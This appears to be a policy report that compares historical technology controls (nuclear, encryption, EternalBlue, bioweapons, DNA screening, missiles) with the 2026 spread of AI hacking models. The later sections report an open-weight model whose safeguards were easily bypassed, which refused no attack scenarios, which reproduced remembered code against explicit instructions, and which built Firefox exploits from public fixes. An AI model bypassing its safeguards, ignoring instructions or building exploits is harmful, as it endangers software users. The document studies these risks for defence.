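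Iraq was a member of the NPT and hid its programme from inspectors, who until 1991 visited only the sites Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War they found large undeclared plants. Iraq had used one enrichment method so wasteful that the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War, and few people had been looking for it. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places in countries that accept it.

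North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year. Its artillery could hit Seoul, which made an attack on its reactor very dangerous, and China continued to trade with it. North Korea is the only state that joined the treaty, left it and then tested a bomb.

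Allison and Herzog worry that technology will now help states hide nuclear weapons programmes. They define an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a state's ability to hide a programme at time t and D is the outside world's ability to detect it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead. P then rises smoothly as AI, 3D printing and design software improve, while D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis such as the discoveries in Iraq. If D stayed at 50, P would overtake it before doubling twice.

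The starting numbers are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the argument rather than as a forecast. They also cite a more optimistic view, that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as many did with older machinery. Libya's unopened boxes support that view. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI differs from machinery because many countries already have people who know how to use it.

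### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Iran had been hedging for two decades. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment plants.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be working, but it also ended inspections there. Iran has not said what happened to its uranium enriched to 60%, and in the third quarter of 2026 inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a fourth plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors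 were due there the next day, when the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that more nuclear sites were hit in a new war that began on 28 February 2026. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Force therefore set back Iran's ability to make more material, but outsiders now know less about the material it already has.

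The attacks may also have made Iran want the bomb more. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal from the NPT an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The week before, the head of Iran's security council had said there was no decision to change nuclear policy. On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided. Iran's two most powerful partners, Russia and China, do not support withdrawal, according to Melnikova's *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (2026), a Russian article on why Iran is unlikely to leave soon.

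The NPT's 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after single regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Half a year later, the treaty's members still disagreed over disarmament, nonproliferation and civilian uses of nuclear technology (Khotcholava, 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*). The treaty remained in force, and there were still nine nuclear powers.

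### Was the number small, or the technology hard?

The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test. By then, five states had tested a bomb and Israel probably had one. Before the treaty, little except secrecy, cost and difficulty kept more states from building one. The American programme Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, even spread the technology by supplying reactors and training to dozens of countries. The difficulty of making fissile material therefore largely explains why few enough states had the bomb in 1968 for a treaty to be useful.

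The small number of nuclear states then made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to agree. Only three of the five recognised nuclear powers supported it at first, and France and China joined in 1992. West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden could renounce the bomb partly because most of their neighbours did not have one. Nuclear programmes had often been responses to earlier ones. The Soviet Union responded to the United States, India partly to China, and Pakistan to India. If each new nuclear state has a 50% chance of provoking one more, stopping one prevents two on average, including the one stopped. If the chance is 80%, it prevents five.

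Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation for the years after 1970. As centrifuges spread and industry grew in many countries, more states became able to build a bomb, but fewer were building one. Politics must have mattered more, whether through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances, sanctions or lack of interest. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in a 2016 study that treaty members were less likely to pursue weapons, even after accounting for reluctant states being more likely to join. Their method cannot fully rule out unmeasured causes, and there is only one nuclear history to study.

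Nuclear weapons stayed hard to build for long enough that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits before most industrial states had a bomb. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, as did South Africa before it joined. If uranium enrichment had been as easy in 1950 as it was in 1990, the treaty's negotiators might have faced twenty nuclear powers, many of them unwilling to disarm.

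### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Most of the criticism in Hatz's review concerns differences between nuclear technology and AI. Hatz replies that comparing them can still be useful, because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

The closest equivalent of enriched uranium is the advanced chip, a physical product made by a few suppliers. Researchers whom Hatz cites have proposed controlling chips for this reason, but they note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that publishing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Unlike a state that gives away a bomb, a developer who publishes a model still has it, and so does everyone else. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck, since rivals can match frontier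 abilities within months. Their claim is roughly right for using published models but too strong for training frontier systems.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can tell from the tiny particles they collect how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Large data centres are visible too, but their appearance doesn't show what they are used for. Mauricio Baker argued in a 2023 study that governments could make AI agreements no harder to check than nuclear ones have been, if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early. This would help much more with large training runs than with models that run on a single server.

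The energy needed to separate uranium fell about fiftyfold between the diffusion plants of the 1940s and the centrifuges that spread from the 1970s. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls fourfold a year, it falls fiftyfold in less than three years. Helen Toner's imagined history, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, therefore resembles AI more than it resembles real nuclear history. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the nuclear system did not need rebuilding every few years. Governments had to repair it after 1974, 1991 and 2003, but they had more than a decade each time.

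Governments owned the early nuclear industry. Until 1964, American law allowed only the government to own bomb-making material, so officials could decide who received it. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they earn money or influence by selling or publishing what they make. A treaty would bind these companies only through national law, though American and Chinese law would cover most of them.

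Hiroshima left little doubt about what a nuclear bomb could do. Hatz reports that several scholars see no similar agreement about the dangers of AI, which makes it harder to persuade governments to accept burdensome limits. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI controls until they share an idea of what a stable balance would be.

Civilian use is the hardest part of the nuclear bargain to reproduce for AI. A country can get most of the benefit of nuclear power without enrichment or plutonium plants by running reactors on imported fuel that is not enriched enough for a bomb. But an AI model that can find flaws in a hospital's software to repair them can also find them to attack. The nearest equivalent to imported fuel is supervised access to a closed model. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would have countries regulate frontier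 AI at home, share its benefits and withhold essential inputs from countries that do not take part. It could also draw a long-standing complaint about the NPT, that a few countries keep a powerful technology for themselves and ask everyone else to do without it.

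## What happened with technologies that could not be kept scarce?

Nuclear weapons stayed rare largely because few states could make the material for them. Strong encryption, hacking tools, biological weapons and shoulder-fired missiles also started with a few governments, which tried to stop others from getting them. These attempts ranged from complete failure to partial success.

### Encryption

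Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had a monopoly on cryptography in the mid-twentieth century, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The monopoly ended in the 1970s, when academics such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published strong methods. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet.

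The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon that companies needed a licence to export. For much of the 1990s, it generally let them export mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken the same computers about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

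Officials enforced these rules at the border, where they could stop a crate of equipment but not a file. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years under arms-export law and then dropped the case. Foreign companies sold comparable products under weaker rules, as WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* noted in 2000. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries. Courts in California and Ohio held that encryption source code is protected speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, although other courts treated it as a working device that the government could restrict.

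Industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress throughout. In September 1999 the Clinton administration gave way and announced that it would allow encryption exports of any key length, with some exceptions (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Technology*). The new rules took effect in January 2000, and industry saw them as a victory (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000). The government still reviewed products before sale and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern" (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001).

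While they lasted, the controls led many companies to ship weak encryption abroad, so millions of ordinary customers had poor protection while anyone determined to hide something could download PGP. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys from the export era, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Officials were right that criminals would use strong encryption, and ransomware gangs now lock their victims' files with it, but online banking and shopping also depend on it.

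### A stolen hacking tool

EternalBlue was a program that took over Windows computers through a flaw unknown to Microsoft. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for more than five years and relied on secrecy to keep others from getting it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction tools that it said came from the NSA, but nobody paid the price it wanted.

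Security experts quoted in Fortune (2017) said the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, inferred the same from the timing. Microsoft cancelled its monthly updates in February 2017 and fixed the flaw in March. By then, the Shadow Brokers had shown only screenshots of code names.

Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) dates Microsoft's fix to 14 March 2017, the Shadow Brokers' publication of the tool to 14 April, and the WannaCry attack to 12 May. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used the tool, infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack came 28 days after the tool was published and 59 days after the fix was released, but most of the victims had not installed the fix.

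Derek Manky of the security firm Fortinet told Fortune that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come of the published tools. Six weeks later, on 27 June, a program called NotPetya used the same exploit, EternalBlue (mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017) records both outbreaks). The White House later put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, more than most estimates for WannaCry. Publishing EternalBlue gave the exploit to both rival states and small gangs. The United States and its allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, while criminals used the exploit to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

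### Biological weapons

Several states had biological weapons programmes by the middle of the twentieth century. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the plan collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it.

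Groups without state backing faced a different obstacle. In 1990 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with thousands of members and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, set up a weapons laboratory. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect released a toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, but its product was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no person was hurt.

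Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with sect members, blamed the sect's poor results with biological weapons on a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot get from written instructions. He said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that biological work takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect did much more harm with chemical weapons, killing 13 people and injuring thousands in its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

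In *CNS Issue Brief*, Bleek counts Aum's programme and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. The letters fit Danzig's explanation, because the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades. But these are only two cases, and Bleek also found that repeated failure did not discourage Aum. A better-trained group with the same persistence might have succeeded. Crude attacks also need much less skill. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill with a common food-poisoning bacterium.

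### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who want a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence with about $300,000 worth of synthetic DNA. The same material costs less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint against engineered pandemics, because nearly every way of causing one requires it and each order shows what the buyer wants and who they are.

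Gene synthesis companies began to screen orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first screening software to the mid-2000s. In November 2009, five companies with about 80% of the world's capacity agreed on a common procedure (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, 2009). But a malicious buyer needs only one small company that doesn't screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers had publicly identifiable screening. A company that skips screening can also charge less and deliver faster than its rivals (*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, 2026).

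IFP argues that screening is not a weakest-link good, although it looks like one. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. A buyer who cannot tell which companies screen faces a similar risk.

Suppose that 80% of companies screen orders and that their checks catch 90% of dangerous ones. A dangerous order placed with a random company then gets through 28% of the time. If refusals have no consequences, a buyer who keeps trying has a 96% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If the first refusal is reported and the police stop the buyer, the chance stays at 28%. Whether the weakest company makes the others' screening ineffective therefore depends on whether refusals are reported and whether buyers know which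 company is the weakest.

In IFP's model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, the benefit rises quickly once 50% to 60% of companies take part, and 80% is a good target. IFP counts about 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Mandatory screening in all three would cover about 69% of companies. Without China it would cover 36%, too few in IFP's model unless many other companies screened voluntarily.

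On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by Nuclear Threat Initiative staff, welcomes the penalties, which include up to five years without federal funding, but notes that privately funded buyers are exempt. The policy may also remove some of the uncertainty that IFP relies on, because laboratories must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and a malicious buyer may be able to find out too.

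American rules could still change behaviour abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign companies to adopt screening to keep selling to the United States. IFP spoke to a German provider that had already bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union introduced shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, also called man-portable air defence systems (MANPADS), in the 1960s for their own infantry. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 RAND study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues, reports that the militant group Black September tried to shoot down the Israeli prime minister's plane with one in Rome in 1973. Since 1975 these missiles have hit about 60 civilian aircraft and killed more than 1,000 people,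 mostly in war zones.

States were the main source of the shoulder-fired missiles that reached armed groups. The United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s, then offered to buy back the unused ones after the Soviet withdrawal, reportedly for more than $100,000 each. Many were never returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance*. As many as 4,000 missiles went missing from Iraqi stores after the 2003 invasion.

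Serious control of these missiles began only in 2000, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms exports, agreed on rules for selling them. It tightened the rules in 2003, a year after militants fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa and missed. The United States also paid other governments to guard or destroy surplus stock. By January 2008 it had helped destroy over 24,000 missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Efforts to Protect International Aviation from Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2008). By 2021 the total was nearly 41,000, including some anti-tank missiles. That was at most about 8% of the 500,000 to 750,000 thought to exist, but the programmes concentrated on badly guarded or unwanted stocks.

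Zeigler and colleagues found 57 armed groups that had the missiles or probably did, yet nobody had attempted an attack on a civilian aircraft between 2007 and their study. They point out that most attacks happened during the wars of the 1980s and 1990s, so the end of those wars may explain the lull as much as the controls do. Equipping 5,000 airliners with their own defenses would have cost $5 billion to $20 billion, at $1 million to $4 million per plane.

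The controls have not kept newer missiles from armed groups. Al-Monitor (2024) reported that groups in the Middle East and North Africa had obtained twelve models. According to the Small Arms Survey (2026), a research group in Geneva, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in Sudan have at least eight models, including a recent Chinese one that no other armed group was known to have. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

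### Why some controls worked better

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Suppliers | Tacit skill needed | Years until non-state actors had it | Control before or after that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None | Hundreds by the 1990s | Low for users | About 30 | Before, under rules meant for equipment | US dropped most controls in 2000 |
| EternalBlue | None | One, then anyone | Low after publication | About 5 | Secrecy before, repair a month before publication | Worldwide attacks within four weeks |
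| Biological weapons | Partial | A few state programmes | High | About 50 for crude attacks | Before, without inspections | States cheated; few attacks by groups |
| Synthetic DNA | Partial | About 200 for gene-length DNA | High for misuse | Companies sold it from the start | Before any known weapon | Patchy screening |
| Shoulder-fired missiles | Yes | Two at first, over 30 countries now | Moderate | Under 10 | Mostly after | Many groups have them, few attacks on airliners |
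| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Nine states | High | None known | Before | Nine states in eighty years |

Timing alone doesn't explain the results. American export rules failed even though they were in place before the public had strong encryption, while missile controls probably helped even though they came decades after armed groups first used the weapons. A fighter has to get a physical missile from somebody, so each one that a government destroys or locks away leaves one fewer to steal. People can copy an encryption program without taking it from anyone, so a late control can't reduce the supply in the same way.

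Legitimate demand also mattered. Ordinary businesses have no use for anti-aircraft missiles, so export rules burdened almost nobody. By the late 1990s, businesses everywhere needed strong encryption, and restricting it had become expensive and unpopular. Synthetic DNA also has many legitimate buyers, but screening lets them keep buying, which may be why several large suppliers support making screening compulsory.

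The suppliers also have to cooperate. American encryption companies lost sales to foreign competitors that faced looser rules, while most large missile exporters accepted similar limits. Where exporters did not accept such limits, as with the Chinese missiles in Sudan, newer weapons kept spreading.

### Can software be controlled?

Software can be kept private for years before it is published. The NSA kept EternalBlue to itself for about five years. Google has kept the code behind its search engine private for more than 25 years, even though billions of people use it, because users send it questions and never receive a copy. But nobody has managed to recall software after someone has published it, as encryption and EternalBlue illustrate.

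Secrecy can also fail without an agency noticing, so it may wrongly believe that it is the only holder of a tool. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used a version of another NSA tool since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copy.

Published software can become less dangerous after its release. Defenders could not take EternalBlue back, but it was useless against a computer with Microsoft's patch. Physical objects can also escape control, as the 57 armed groups with missiles show. Whether a technology requires a scarce input, a supplier's permission or long practice is a better predictor of control than whether it is software.

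### Disasters that never came

The famous cases are a biased sample. If twenty dangerous tools spread and two caused well-known disasters, someone who studied only those two would conclude that spread always ends badly, although it did so one time in ten.

Anyone can download a fuzzer, a program that finds software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes fuzzers as having been "superhuman" at this for years. Defenders adopted them widely, helped by having better access than attackers to the systems being tested. But the essay concedes that the transition to the internet age was rough, with teenagers able to knock major websites offline. Fuzzers also only find flaws, so their history is a weaker guide to AI models that can write working exploits too.

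Successful controls are just as easy to overlook. Nobody reports a missile that stayed in locked storage, and DNA companies rarely announce the orders they refuse. Failed attackers also leave few traces. A group that gave up on biological weapons after a month would not appear in Bleek's count.

Quiet periods can also be luck. Even with a 9% chance each year of an attempted missile attack on a civilian aircraft, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no attempts in twelve years. Similarly, no weapon made with synthetic DNA is known, but this is weak evidence about the future because few people so far have had the skill to make one.

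### Which case does AI resemble?

Training a frontier model is most like making bomb material or missiles, since all three take costly equipment and experienced staff. Matching an existing capability is more like ordering DNA, though the cost of matching falls faster. The DNA for a poliovirus became at least 300 times cheaper in 24 years. If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls fourfold each year, it becomes 300 times cheaper in just over four years.

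The holders of a closed model are in the position the NSA was in before its EternalBlue exploit was stolen. Once published, a model is more like encryption, since copies cost almost nothing and many people have honest uses for them. A published model is also harder to defend against than a published exploit. Microsoft could repair the one flaw that EternalBlue used, but people can use a model to look for new ones.

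How often a widely available technology is misused depends on the kind of harm. WannaCry spread from computer to computer without a skilled operator, and AI agents are making more kinds of hacking possible with as little skill. Biological weapons still require laboratory work, so the risk depends mainly on how much of the practical skill that Aum lacked a model can teach. IFP thinks AI will soon let many more people carry out advanced biological work, which would remove much of the protection that the need for tacit knowledge has provided. Preventing attacks would then depend more on screening DNA orders.

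A supervised AI service resembles a company that sells DNA, since both can refuse a suspicious request and report it. An open-weight model is more like a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Manufacturers can build that check into a machine, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

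## What happened when AI hacking ability spread in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic had an AI model that could build complete attacks on software by itself, and the company chose who could use it. By the end of August, anyone could download a model with similar skill. These events test the hypothesis that a capability becomes a weakest-link problem as it spreads. If the hypothesis is right, Anthropic's restrictions should have lost most of their effect once another developer published the weights of a similar model, and safety should then have depended on whoever was slowest to repair their software.

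### From selected defenders to anyone

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It withheld the model from commercial release and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to find flaws first. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

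Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, its June release, and all of the improvement came from further training. Much of that was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Axios reported that the model had practised cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore did not need to train a bigger model from scratch to get these gains.

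Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, during which it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai published the weights at the end of the two weeks, on or about 28 August. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview had kept this level of hacking skill from becoming generally available for 143 days.

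Keeping AI hacking ability scarce for longer would have required every developer able to match Mythos Preview to hold back. Persuading Z.ai alone to do so would probably have delayed its spread by about ten weeks, because on 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June release.

### GLM-5.3's skill and safeguards

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

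By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 was level with Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models with safeguards, so it gains if governments and customers come to fear open ones. But organisations with less at stake also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

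The security research firm Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

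Irregular also found a reason to doubt some scores. In one test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but it can't do this with private software it has never seen, such as a hospital's. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so high scores on open-source code may overstate the abilities of closed models as well as GLM-5.3.

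In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. GLM-5.3 also did not refuse any of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Stronger safeguards would have protected Z.ai's own online service, but anyone running the weights privately could have removed them.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's public source code before it releases the version that contains them, and labels them as ordinary improvements. A skilled reader can still work out which flaw a change repairs and attack anyone running the current version. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. In the past, exploiting it took a lot of expertise or special access to a frontier model.

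*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

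Epoch AI targeted six Firefox releases, from 156.0 to 158.0.1, which covered every version current between 17 September and 26 October. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, the model received a copy of the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of each release. The researchers first told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It then chose the flaws and planned the attack without help.

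GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It had up to 48 hours per release, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped it, including Z.ai's. Z.ai had published the weights in August, before these fixes existed, so the fixes could not have been in the model's training data.

Some details make the result less alarming. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and a real attacker would have to pay some of that. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second, unpublished flaw to get around the browser's other protections, so the six successes were not independent. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The same approach failed against Google Chrome,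 although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying.

An attacker also has to get people to visit the page, but needs only a tiny fraction of Firefox's roughly 200 million users. If each stolen login were worth $1, an attack that cost $1,000 would break even after 1,000 victims, or one user in 200,000.

Firefox users could not have protected themselves by updating promptly, because Mozilla had not yet shipped the repaired version. Their safety depended on its release schedule. If fixes become public at random times during the week and ship in the next weekly release, an attacker who needs 48 hours would finish before the fix ships 71% of the time, and one who needs 12 hours would do so 93% of the time. With daily releases, an attacker who needs 48 hours would never finish before the fix ships, and one who needs 12 hours would do so half the time.

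People who install updates late stay exposed for longer, as the victims of WannaCry did in 2017. Epoch AI did not test late updating. A user is protected only once Mozilla has written and shipped the fix and the user has installed it, so faster work on one step cannot fully make up for a long delay in another.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the final release faster. Keeping source code secret gives only partial protection. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could use the compiled program, without the source code, to work out what fixes in Windows had changed. Epoch AI has not tried this with open-weight models but expects the problem to grow.

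### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

Researchers and companies recorded over 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), by the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

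VulnCheck has criticized Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Z.ai also keeps a ledger, which lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws recorded in 2025 | under 50,000 |
| Flaws recorded in 2026, to mid-November | over 100,000 |
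| Exploited in 2025, at 1.4% | under 700 |
| Exploited in 2026, at 1.4% | about 1,400 |
| Flaws found by defenders in Glasswing | over 10,000 |
| In Anthropic's ledger, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| In Anthropic's ledger, marked fixed | 217 |

The share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total roughly doubled, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. If none of the extra flaws had been exploited, the share would have fallen below 0.7%. The share is a poor measure of damage, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 200,000 computers. It may also rise later, because attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws.

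Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws that VulnCheck counted as reported or fixed. The true share could be higher, because the ledger may have missed some repairs and large companies in Glasswing may have fixed their own products without listing the flaws there. Even so, the backlog is large, since AI greatly increased the number of flaws found without a similar increase in repairs. Finding flaws is close to a best-shot good, meaning that one good searcher can find a flaw on everyone's behalf. Repairing a flaw takes work from the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and then from everyone who uses the program.

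In October, people began to speak of "Black October" after a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Lambert does not treat that case as good evidence of harm from AI, since cryptocurrency thefts were common long before then.

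### Disaster or turbulence?

Several people had predicted worse. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software. Anthropic said more cautiously that the spread of such skills could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In late April, Chmura forecast more attacks on known but unrepaired flaws over the following months.

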